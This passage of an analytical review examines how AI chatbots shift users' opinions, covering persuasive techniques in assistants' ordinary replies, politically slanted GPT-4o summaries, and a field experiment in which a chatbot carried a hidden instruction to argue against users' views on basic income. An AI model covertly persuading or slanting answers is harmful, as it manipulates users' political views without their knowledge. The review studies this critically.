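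The new attitudes also held up when the researchers showed voters an opposing advertisement. The elaboration likelihood model predicts this resistance for attitudes that people have thought through, but the resistance does not prove that these voters did so.

### Comparisons over weeks and months

*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that compared a story with a non-narrative message and measured the effects immediately and again later. The non-narrative messages gave reasons and evidence but did not necessarily use statistics, and nearly all the studies were about health. The follow-ups took place 1 to 180 days later, 62 days on average.

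Oschatz and Marker found that the persuasive advantage of stories did not shrink overall, measuring 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later. They note that the elaboration likelihood model could predict a shrinking advantage, because people absorbed in a plot may have little attention or motivation left for examining arguments. Stories also had a larger effect on behaviour at the later measurement, by 0.15 standard deviations, although only four studies measured behaviour then.

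They interpret the stable gap as a sign that the effects of both kinds of message fade together. But if both fade and the gap stays the same, the story must lose a smaller share of its effect than the factual message. Suppose a story initially changes attitudes by 0.40 and a factual message by 0.26, a gap of 0.14. If each lost half its effect, the gap would shrink to 0.07. The gap would also stay at 0.14 if neither effect faded. It is impossible to tell which happened from the meta-analysis, because it did not compare either message with no message.

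However, Oschatz and Marker also found that the advantage of stories was smaller when measured after longer delays, by 0.002 per day. They describe this as close to zero, but over 30 days it adds up to 0.06, more than a third of the average later advantage. Studies with longer follow-ups may also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the advantage fades.

For beliefs, as opposed to attitudes, stories had no clear advantage at either time. This contrasts with Graeber and colleagues' result, which an older experiment contradicts outright. In *The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change* (1994), each participant read one message containing either a story or statistics. Statistics were more persuasive overall and still had an effect after 48 hours, while stories did not. Vividly presented statistics still had an effect after a week.

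Memory may explain part of the disagreement. Participants in the 1994 study read only one message, and Graeber and colleagues found that the effects of statistics and stories faded almost equally when people had only one product to remember. That would explain why stories did not last longer in 1994, but not why statistics did. Ecker and colleagues (2020) also found no special advantage for stories in correcting misinformation, in experiments that varied the delay before testing. The form of a message does not seem to determine how long its effect lasts.

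### Testing whether stories make people think

The best defence of the model is that stories and personal conversations can also provoke elaboration. Petty and Cacioppo accept that people can elaborate on feelings that are relevant to what they are judging, and how a policy affects someone is relevant to whether it is fair. Canvassers also ended by asking voters whether and why they had changed their minds. Kalla and Broockman expected this to encourage elaboration, but they did not test what happened without it.

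Another experiment by Graeber and colleagues could support either explanation. They asked some participants who had received a statistic, or a single rating without details, to imagine and write a typical review. This made no meaningful difference to their immediate estimates, but a day later the effect on estimates was 7.3 points, compared with 5.4 for people who had not been asked to write one. Petty and Cacioppo could say that thoughts people generate themselves make a change last. But inventing a review does not add evidence about the product or involve examining the existing evidence, so a more distinctive memory seems the better explanation.

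People can think about a story without evaluating it. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that false stories led people to mentally simulate the events. People were more confident in the beliefs they formed after false stories than after false numbers, even though the beliefs formed after stories were further from what a rational person would conclude. The effect seemed to occur even among people who said the story had not influenced them. If any vivid thought counts as elaboration, the elaboration likelihood model can explain any story's lasting effect after the fact.

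An argument quality test would prevent this. Researchers could write strong and weak versions of both a story and a statistical message. The strong story might describe an immigrant whom the proposed policy would have helped, and the weak one an equally moving hardship that the policy would not affect. If both stories changed attitudes equally, readers probably weren't examining whether the story supported the policy. If those attitudes still lasted for months, elaboration would be a poor explanation. If the strong story worked much better, the defence would be more credible, especially if attitudes changed by statistics lasted equally long when people had examined the statistics just as carefully. The same test would work for chatbots that researchers instruct to tell stories.

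A further step could separate elaboration from memory. After participants had read the message and given their first opinion, the researchers could show some of them several similar messages on other subjects. These participants would have thought about the original message as much as the others had, so elaboration alone gives no reason to expect their attitudes to fade faster. The memory explanation predicts that they would, particularly after a statistic. Graeber and colleagues varied competition from similar messages for imaginary products, but the canvassing experiments did not vary it for attitudes people already held.

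## An audit of the persuasive techniques assistants use when nobody asks them to persuade

How much the results on statistics and stories matter for AI assistants depends on what assistants put in their answers. In 2026, Poungpeth and colleagues counted the persuasive techniques in five language models' replies to everyday questions. Their audit tests the first step in the prediction, that assistants make informational appeals even when nobody has asked them to persuade.

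### Six thousand simulated conversations

The researchers took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. One question was why so many people now have gluten intolerance or allergies when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years. Another was whether a service that promotes social media accounts could get a YouTube channel suspended.

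Language models then played both sides of a conversation about each question. The model playing the user replied in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing, correcting the assistant or sharing an anecdote. It ended the conversation once it judged that the user had the information they wanted. The assistant was Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 or Qwen3.

The assistant received one of two prompts. The ordinary prompt asked only for the next response an AI would make. The persuasive prompt described the assistant as an expert in simplifying complex information and told it to convince the user that its answer was correct. Combining 40 questions, 15 styles, 5 models and 2 prompts gives 6,000 conversations.

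Gemini 2.5 Flash also labelled each of the assistant's replies with up to three techniques from a list of 40 that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024. The techniques include logical appeal, which explains the reasoning behind a claim; framing, which puts a situation in a particular light; and reflective thinking, which prompts users to work out their own reasons. For comparison, Gemini labelled 372 human comments taken from the ten most upvoted under each post.

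### What the assistants wrote

With the ordinary prompt, all but 3 of the 7,657 turns contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of the human comments. The table shows how often three of the techniques appeared. The figures marked "about" are calculated from differences that Poungpeth and colleagues report.

| Technique | Assistants, ordinary prompt | Assistants, persuasive prompt | Human comments |
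|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Framing | 34.3% | about 53% | about 5% |
| Reflective thinking | about 21% | 3.7% | about 3% |

Almost every turn contained a persuasive technique, but the researchers defined techniques broadly. One of the examples they gave Gemini was a reply explaining how nicotine patches reduce cravings, which they labelled a logical appeal. By that standard, nearly any answer that gives a reason is persuasive, so the mix of techniques is more informative than the share of turns that contained one.

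Most of the reasons apparently came without figures. The list labels statistics and other evidence separately, as evidence-based persuasion. That label ranked just below encouragement, which appeared in 19.6% of turns, so evidence was prominent in fewer than one turn in five. Graeber and colleagues observed that people forget statistics quickly, but that finding is therefore relevant to only a minority of these answers. The messages that Oschatz and Marker compared with stories are probably a closer match, since they gave reasons but did not necessarily use statistics.

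The techniques assistants used varied widely by topic. Logical appeals appeared in 82.0% of turns about questions from the explanation forum, 78.0% of those about marketing and 75.9% of those about politics. Assuming each topic contributed the same number of turns, the figure for mental health would be only about 40%. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of mental-health turns, and affirmation, compliments and appeals to positive emotion were also more common there than in other topics. The assistant that answers a student's question about depression with two statistics is therefore not very typical of the audit. The comparison between topics rests on only ten questions for each, regardless of how many conversations the models generated from them.

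The style of the simulated user mattered less. Assistants cited evidence more often in response to factual questions and complimented users more often when they shared anecdotes, but logical appeals remained the most common technique with every style. The differences between models were clearer. Claude Sonnet 4 made logical appeals 9.2 percentage points more often than the average, while Qwen3 appealed to positive emotion 11.1 points more often. Poungpeth and colleagues see these differences as a sign that a model's persuasive techniques depend on how its developer trained it. If so, the profiles may already be out of date, because developers have since released newer models.

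When told to persuade, the models relied even more on logic and framing, and almost stopped prompting users to reflect. The method may exaggerate that drop. The persuasive prompt also emphasised simplification, which could discourage open questions. Gemini could assign only three labels to a turn, so more framing left less room to label other techniques.

Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that research on models designed to be as persuasive as possible bears little resemblance to everyday conversations. But logical appeals and framing were the two most common techniques under both prompts. This overlap makes it plausible that some results about directed persuasion also apply to incidental persuasion.

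### How far to trust the labels and the human comparison

To check the labels, two experts labelled 53 of the assistants' replies themselves and discussed their disagreements. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.847 when pooled across all the labels, but 0.597 when averaged across techniques, which counts rare techniques as much as common ones. The experts therefore seem to have agreed well about common techniques and less well about rare ones. For 65 Reddit comments, both figures were above 0.9.

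Gemini's precision was only 58.3% for the assistants' replies and 60.8% for the human comments, which suggests that about four in ten of its labels matched neither expert's judgement. The gap in logical appeals between assistants and humans is probably too large for such errors to explain, but differences of a few percentage points between models or techniques may not be real.

Appeals to negative emotion were 10.3 points more common in the human comments than in the assistants' replies, and testimony from non-experts, such as personal experience, was 7.8 points more common. These differences are hard to interpret because the commenters often weren't giving advice. One of the political posts, for example, was a news headline about demands for Jared Kushner to resign. The commenters were reacting to the headline in front of an audience, whereas the assistants were answering a question the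 researchers had made from it, about whether Kushner had really abandoned a national COVID-19 testing plan for political advantage.

Upvotes also favour comments that many readers enjoyed or agreed with, which may be the angriest or funniest. A fairer comparison would ask people to answer the same one-sentence questions privately and at similar length. The audit is evidence that assistants give reasons more often than popular Reddit comments do, but it is much weaker evidence about how a friend or counsellor would have replied.

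The assistants' side was artificial too. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that simulated conversations may not match real users' experience. Asking a model for the response that "AI would make" could also lead it to imitate a stereotypical assistant. The researchers preferred this prompt partly because it produced more long, polite replies with bullet points, which they considered realistic.

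### From techniques to routes

Poungpeth and colleagues conclude from these counts that models persuade mainly by the central route and humans lean toward the peripheral one. The audit had no human readers, so it didn't measure how much people thought about the messages or whether their beliefs changed. The conclusion follows only if people elaborate when they read reasons and don't when they read emotional or social appeals, and there are grounds to doubt both assumptions.

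A list of possible causes of gluten intolerance, like the 40% figure in the counselling example, can be an argument for a reader who considers each cause and a peripheral cue for a reader who notices only that the list is long. The second kind of reader may be more common, since *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* describes the peripheral route as people's default because it takes less effort.

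An appealing source can make people think more, too. Kruglanski and Thompson's *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999) describes a 1983 experiment by Puckett and colleagues in which people examined a message's arguments more carefully when its source was socially attractive. Attractiveness therefore increased agreement with strong arguments and reduced agreement with weak ones. An encouraging assistant might similarly get a user to read its advice closely and notice any flaws.

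Encouragement may also put the user in a good mood, whose effect depends on how much the user is already thinking. Kruglanski and Thompson cite work by Petty and colleagues suggesting that people who are thinking very little may transfer the good mood to whatever the message recommends. With a moderate amount of thought, a good mood can reduce scrutiny, and people who are thinking hard may have more favourable thoughts about the arguments. Counting encouraging replies doesn't show which of these effects occurred.

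If logical appeals indicated the central route, the audit's prompt telling models to persuade would have moved them towards it. But Poungpeth and colleagues interpret the loss of reflective questions under that prompt as a sign that the models were steering users instead of encouraging them to think carefully. That interpretation fits the elaboration likelihood model better than their claim about routes does, because in that theory lasting change comes from people's own thoughts. Asking someone what has stopped them from quitting smoking before invites such thoughts directly, although a user can ignore the question as easily as a statistic.

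Assistants also used some emotional techniques more often than the human commenters did. They offered encouragement 9.1 points more often and used alliance building, which presents the speaker as a partner, 9.4 points more often. They gave compliments at about the same rate. Even if each technique corresponded to a route, the assistants would have used more of some peripheral techniques as well as more of the central ones.

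Researchers who build tools for analysing text use similar classifications. *Persuasion Index* (2026) scores texts on logical, emotional and credibility appeals, and associates these appeals with the two routes. The scores are a reasonable way to compare persuasive language in, say, advertisements and political debates, but they don't measure how readers processed the text.

Researchers would have to study users to find out which route they take. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* recommends comparing AI and human persuaders while manipulating whether the target takes the central or the peripheral route. Researchers could do this by showing the audited replies to real users, some with a personal stake in the question and others with a distracting task. If logical appeals worked equally well on distracted users, even when the logic was poor, counting those appeals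 would reveal little about elaboration.

### Surveys that sort chatbot features into routes

In many surveys of chatbot users, researchers also decide in advance which features persuade by the central route and which by the peripheral route. In *Would an AI chatbot persuade you* (2023), Chen, Yin and Gong surveyed 530 people who had used AI chatbots about accepting shopping recommendations. They classed the reliability and accuracy of the recommendations as central cues, and the chatbot's human-like empathy and the choice of recommendations it offered as peripheral cues. Both kinds were associated with a stronger intention to follow the recommendations, apparently because users trusted the chatbot more.

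*Factors affecting the use of ChatGPT* describes a common framework that borrows argument quality and source credibility from the elaboration likelihood model. Researchers who use the framework treat the relevance and accuracy of information as central factors, and the source's expertise and trustworthiness as peripheral ones.

A questionnaire of this kind records what people think of a chatbot, but not how they formed that opinion. People may rate a recommendation as accurate because they compared it with ten independent reviews or because it was confidently worded, and they may rate a chatbot as trustworthy after spending weeks checking its answers. So even when both ratings predict people's intentions, the result doesn't show whether people used both the central and peripheral routes.

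Cause and effect may also run the other way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found in *Is AI chatbot recommendation convincing customer?* that, among 411 Chinese consumers, those who considered a chatbot's recommendations reliable and accurate trusted the technology more and felt less threatened by it. Accurate answers could lead people to trust a chatbot, but people who already trust it could also assume its answers are accurate. The Missouri experiment on comprehensive exams avoided this ambiguity because the experimenters decided who heard strong or weak arguments.

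Labeling cues as central or peripheral can lead to a misleading conclusion. In the elaboration likelihood model, which kind of cue matters more depends on how much people elaborate. The 2026 thesis *Do Generative Chatbot Persuade Users?* instead takes the model to mean that central cues dominate in general. Its survey of 438 experienced users linked information quality to "cognitive" trust and human-like characteristics to "emotional" trust. Emotional trust had the stronger association with how useful people found the information, which the thesis presents as contrary to the model. The survey didn't measure elaboration, so its result neither supports nor contradicts the model.

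Whether something is a cue or an argument also depends on what people are judging. In *Trust, Usefulness, and Satisfaction in ChatGPT Adoption*, Lee, Lai and colleagues surveyed 359 Vietnamese university students about trusting ChatGPT and continuing to use it. They classed information quality as central, and fairness, accountability and transparency as peripheral. But when a student is deciding whether to rely on ChatGPT, its lack of bias and its readiness to admit mistakes are among its merits, just as a cosy evening was one of the coffee's merits for some of the people who saw Snyder and DeBono's advertisements. If the student were judging ChatGPT's claim about taxes, its general reputation for fairness would be more like a cue.

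Lee and colleagues also found that the association between information quality and trust was less than half as strong among frequent users as among infrequent ones. People may stop examining the chatbot's answers once using it becomes a habit, which would weaken the case that regular users elaborate on its arguments. But frequent users may also have examined its answers earlier and decided then how far to trust it. The survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show whether anyone's scrutiny declined.

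For the same reason, these surveys cannot test the prediction about durability. Lee and colleagues repeat the claim that the central route produces longer-lasting attitudes, but they measured how strongly students intend to keep using ChatGPT. A student could intend to use it for years without any particular answer having changed their beliefs. Chen and colleagues also measured intentions, in their case to follow recommendations.

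## Chatbot answers that shift opinions without being designed to

Unlike surveys of chatbot users, experiments can show whether an ordinary answer changes anyone's mind, because they give some people the answer and others something else to read or do. A few research teams have run such experiments with models that nobody had told to persuade.

### Summaries of a strike and a student protest

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short summaries of two historical events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was the 1968 campaign by the Third World Liberation Front, in which student groups demanded courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

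Some participants read text from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. For the default summaries, the researchers told GPT-4o only to write as a historian and teacher. For the other two versions, they first used survey data to give it liberal or conservative opinions. All the summaries were factually accurate.

After each summary, participants answered questions about related current issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether school curricula should promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

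| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Only the default summaries test incidental persuasion, because the researchers deliberately slanted the other two versions. Readers of the default summaries ended up slightly more liberal than readers of Wikipedia, a difference about half as large as the one the liberal version produced.

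The evidence for this default effect is fairly thin. The liberal summaries moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The default summaries had no statistically significant effect in any of the three groups, and a further analysis moderately supported the conclusion that they had no effect. Small effects are harder to detect in subgroups, but if the default summaries shifted opinion on average, they must have shifted some readers' opinions.

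The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it shows that the two texts had different effects, but not how far either one moved people from the opinions they already held. It does not show that Wikipedia's version was the neutral one either.

The slant does not seem to be limited to these two events. GPT-4o also tended to use liberal framing in default summaries of similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, even when the researchers dropped the instruction to write as a historian. They did not test whether those other summaries changed readers' opinions.

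### From a historical account to an opinion

A chatbot can summarize a strike without arguing that strikes are justified, so readers have to make that connection themselves. One reader might learn why the workers walked out, wonder what else they could have done, and conclude that strikes are sometimes reasonable, which would be elaboration. Another might feel good about strikers because the wording was sympathetic, which would be closer to the peripheral route.

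Shu and colleagues report neither a measure of how much readers thought nor a later follow-up. The differences between groups of readers don't show how much they thought either. The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives, but the liberal summaries also moved conservatives, by 0.19 points. If readers were thinking of objections to texts they disagreed with, that would explain the first result but not the second. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's own leanings. If this made the conservative summaries less convincing, the asymmetry would be due more to GPT-4o's writing than to its readers.

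The study used unfamiliar events, which gives some reason to doubt that the effect would last. In an interview for Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026), Karell said that the researchers would probably have found no effect with well-known events such as the September 11 attacks, because people already have firm attitudes to them. But by Petty and Cacioppo's reasoning, readers also have fewer beliefs to connect a new opinion with when an event is unfamiliar, so the unfamiliarity that made the effect measurable may also make it fade.

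Finding out whether the default effect lasts would take a much larger experiment. If half of it remained after a month, researchers would need roughly 3,200 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Shu and colleagues had an average of about 480 per group.

In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. This is consistent with the elaboration likelihood model, in which repeated cues can eventually produce lasting attitudes. But repetition does not guarantee a large effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report that a chatbot secretly instructed to argue its case moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks.

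### Conversations about candidates and policies

An earlier experiment tested conversations rather than summaries. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 695 registered voters to discuss politics with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo before the 2024 US presidential election, when Joe Biden was still expected to face Donald Trump. The researchers told the models to talk about the two candidates' policies, but not to persuade anyone. Another 240 voters wrote down their own political thoughts instead. Before and after, the voters divided 100 points between Biden and Trump to show which way they leaned.

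Compared with writing, a conversation with Claude raised Biden's share by 1.7 points, one with Llama by 1.5 and one with GPT-4 by 2.3. Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. This figure makes the change look larger than it was, because someone who moved from an even split to 51 points for Biden counted as a new Biden voter, and about a quarter of the initially neutral participants moved towards Biden.

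The comparison with writing addresses the concern that people become surer of a view simply by expressing it. It does not show whether the same information from a newspaper would have had the same effect.

Some participants who moved towards Biden praised the points the language model had made. They may have weighed those points carefully, or they may just have been impressed by how many there were. Potter and colleagues did not measure elaboration or check the effect at a later date, and they acknowledge that it may have been temporary.

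Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern on policy issues. Voters who discussed an issue with a language model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the position the researchers had measured for that model. People more interested in politics were no more or less affected. This doesn't show whether they thought harder, because interest could make people both notice good points and raise more objections, and the two effects could cancel out.

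A visible slant seems to have put some people off. Several Trump supporters in Potter and colleagues' experiment complained that the model was biased, and some ended up supporting Trump more strongly. By contrast, one participant who cut Trump's share from 70 to 55 points said the model had criticised Biden's record and "wasn't biased". Potter and colleagues suggest that subtler answers worked better on Trump supporters, but the correlation was weak and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.39). Among neutral voters, answers that favoured Biden more strongly were associated with larger shifts towards him.

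Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, also saw resistance when they deliberately slanted a chatbot. Their chatbots gave the same facts about US defence spending but framed them neutrally, in favour of increases or in favour of cuts. Participants' preferences moved with the framing on average, but about a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. The experiment was small and exploratory, and the researchers excluded 178 of the 514 people they recruited. Many of those excluded had dropped out or stopped talking to the chatbot early.

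### When no one seems to be persuading

Psychologists studied how a speaker's apparent intentions affect persuasion long before chatbots existed. In 1979, Petty and Cacioppo warned some students that a message was meant to persuade them. The warning made students argue back more and agree less when the topic affected them personally, but made little difference otherwise.

Walster and Festinger (1962) removed the appearance of persuasion instead. Students on a tour heard two people playing down the link between smoking and cancer. Some students believed the speakers knew they were there, while others thought they were overhearing a private conversation. A week later, the students filled in what looked like an unrelated medical survey, and those who thought they had been eavesdropping had changed their opinions more. Such delayed measurements are rare in this line of research, but this one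 shows only the difference between the groups after a week, not how much of any initial effect lasted.

Neither finding holds everywhere. Brock and Becker's 1965 paper is titled *Ineffectiveness of "overheard" counterpropaganda*. In *Forewarned and forearmed*, a 2003 meta-analysis of research on warnings, Wood and Quinn quote a reviewer who found the effects "frustratingly elusive". They also cite a review by Cialdini and Petty, who concluded that people typically become more resistant if a warning reveals only that someone intends to persuade them.

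A recent experiment suggests that warnings can reduce chatbots' influence on opinions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with models instructed to change participants' views. Some first read a short notice that chatbots can sound confident while being wrong, and that people can prompt them to persuade or to present one side. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the model would take made no detectable difference.

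The notice mentioned mistakes as well as persuasion, so it may have worked partly by making the chatbot seem less reliable. Participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly, which is evidence against that explanation, but they may still have doubted what the chatbot said in this particular conversation. Orchinik and Rand did not measure whether warned participants thought more about what they read or simply discounted it.

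An ordinary answer from an assistant comes with no such warning, which should make an incidental argument more persuasive at first. How long the change lasts is harder to predict. A warning can make people think more, but mainly of objections. According to the elaboration likelihood model, attitudes that change despite those objections should be unusually durable, while attitudes that change without such effort could fade sooner. Unannounced influence might therefore change opinions more at first, with a smaller share of that change lasting.

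This does not follow for every user. Someone with a personal stake in the answer, such as the student who asked about depression, may think hard about it without looking for objections, and the model then predicts lasting change if the arguments seem good. A survey participant reading about a 1919 strike has much less at stake, and in the 1979 experiment a warning hardly affected people with little at stake. The experiments on summaries and candidates therefore leave out the users for whom the model most strongly predicts lasting change.

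### Learning from the same answers

An answer that changes someone's opinion may also teach them something. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues asked 1,147 people in the UK to each research two of four political topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) using either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated true and false statements about all four topics before and afterwards.

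Doing research made people believe true statements more and false ones less, and chatbots worked about as well as search. The estimated difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had planned to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible, so the result is compatible with an advantage slightly larger than that for either method. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users.

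Participants also came to agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones about the topics they had researched, to a similar extent whether they had used a chatbot or a search engine. A shift in opinion after talking to a chatbot therefore doesn't by itself show that the chatbot was biased, because reading about the subject elsewhere may have the same effect. Shu and colleagues' comparison with Wikipedia is stronger evidence of bias, since both groups had read about the same events.

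Luettgau and colleagues also found that GPT-4o had much the same effect on beliefs in true and false statements even when they instructed it to persuade or agree with the user. Perhaps a chatbot's instructions make less difference to what people believe when they are looking up facts. Such people also have a reason to pay attention, although the researchers did not measure how carefully participants thought.

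The educational benefit and the risk of political influence both depend on how long the changes last. Luettgau and colleagues tested people only before and after the research session, so they could not tell whether the new knowledge lasted as long as the new opinions. If people soon forgot the facts but kept the more progressive opinions, the benefit would be brief but the influence would remain. If they remembered the facts, they could at least use them to reconsider their opinions.

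## Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued its case in passing

The small effects of GPT-4o's summaries would matter more if they added up over months of use, as Karell suggested they might. Velez and colleagues looked for this kind of build-up by giving people a chatbot to use for their own purposes for about three months.

The chatbot had a hidden instruction to change users' minds, so the experiment tested covert directed persuasion rather than incidental persuasion. But it still shows what can happen when people come across an argument in passing, because users had not asked for the chatbot's arguments and met them during conversations about something else.

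### A hidden instruction

The researchers emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them enrolled on a platform built to resemble ChatGPT or Claude. Participants could import a summary of their preferences from an assistant they already used. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid them to use the chatbot for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so that it would be familiar before it began to argue. Average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

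The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups:

- For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions.
- Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot overtly argued against their view.

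The chatbot argued against a basic income to people who supported it and for it to people who opposed it, and the researchers picked a side at random for people who were neutral. They instructed the chatbot to raise the subject only when a conversation touched on a related one, such as jobs, taxes or automation, and at most once per conversation. It would then explain what a basic income is and add one or two sentences of argument. Someone who asked for help with a budget after losing a job might read, at the end of the reply, that a basic income would give people in that position something to fall back on.

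Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it, which should have made persuasion easier. At the end, they asked three questions about the policy to measure how far attitudes had moved in the direction the chatbot argued.

| | Eight weeks of arguments in passing | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
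| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift on a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median length of the sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The 95% interval for the effect of arguments made in passing runs from about zero to 0.069, so the true effect may be negligible. Surveys in seven of the eight weeks also detected no effect and no clear sign that one was building. This is a weak test of repetition, however, because the average participant had only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side.

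### Many users never met the argument

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the first group to see at least one mention of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics story in the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 60% of the first group had seen a mention.

Some mentions hedged instead of arguing the assigned side. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met at least one real argument for that side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by this share gives an estimate for the people who met an argument because of the instruction:

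0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The researchers calculated a more precise figure, 0.068 standard deviations, by assuming that the instruction changed attitudes only through those arguments. If the hedged mentions also had an effect, 0.068 is too high. Even 0.068 is less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation, so the people who never encountered an argument account for only part of the gap.

Politics is also a small part of ordinary use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in September and found that 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. These shares rise as an election approaches. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched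 on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting.

Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* gives a lower figure of about half a percent for April and May, apparently because it counts only conversations that are mainly about politics. It argues that this small share can still matter because the total number of conversations is so large that many people are learning about their government this way.

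Chatbots that contact people first also struggle to get their attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in which a chatbot texted voters and 1.7% of them replied. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, concludes that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

This limit is much weaker for incidental persuasion. A company promoting one policy has to wait for users to raise a related subject, whereas an assistant that gives reasons in its ordinary answers is already on the user's subject. Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one persuasive technique in nearly every reply they audited. Users may therefore encounter incidental arguments constantly, though seldom several on the same subject. They also have more reason to pay attention, because the arguments bear on what they asked. The student with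 depression wanted advice about getting help, while someone drawing up a budget has not asked for an opinion on national policy.

### Too little exposure or too little thought

The elaboration likelihood model could explain the rest of the gap. A person who wants a budget has little motivation to examine two sentences about basic income, so the sentences could persuade only as a cue, and cues may need many repetitions to have a lasting effect. Alternatively, people may have thought about the arguments as much as they would have elsewhere, but seen too few of them to change their minds.

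A rough calculation seems to count against the second explanation. People who saw any argument for the assigned side saw one in an average of about 2.7 conversations. At 54 words per conversation, that is roughly 150 words over eight weeks, or about 70% of the 212 words in the overt conversation, but the effect was less than a fifth as large. However, the count includes only sentences that name basic income, and a long conversation probably contains other supporting material. The short mentions may also have repeated one another, while the overt chatbot could answer a user's objections.

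Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention is much weaker than a sustained conversation full of information. This is consistent with *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which attributes AI's advantage over human persuaders to its ability to supply a lot of information quickly. But it doesn't settle the question, because a long conversation both provides more arguments and demands more attention.

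The researchers also tested whether people with more exposure changed their attitudes more. They replayed each participant's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings the chatbot would have. Comparing people by how often they had discussed basic income would have been misleading, since those who talk about economics may differ in other ways and the chatbot itself could affect what they discussed. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on their attitudes was no larger.

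Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that the message did little to persuade even those who received it. But the difference in exposure was only about one conversation. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, one more would add about 0.03 standard deviations, which is less than the margin of error on the main result. The experiment could easily have missed a difference of that size, and it provides very little evidence about the effect of 20 or 50 such conversations.

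Comparing the two sides of the argument gives the exposure explanation some support. The overt conversation moved supporters of basic income more than opponents (0.42 versus 0.22 standard deviations), but arguments in passing moved opponents more than supporters (0.057 versus 0.022). The chatbot could work in arguments for basic income more easily, so people assigned to hear them had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned the policy, compared with 1.8 for those assigned to hear arguments against it. However, the arguments in favour were also more direct, and the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the results.

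Suspicion is a less likely explanation, even though people can argue back when they know someone is trying to persuade them. Users in the first group rated their chatbot as more biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and more likely to be trying to persuade them (by 0.13) than did people whose chatbot had no hidden instruction. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But participants noticed the persuasion far more in the overt conversation, which they rated 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than a conversation about autumn. The overt conversation still changed their attitudes about ten times as much.

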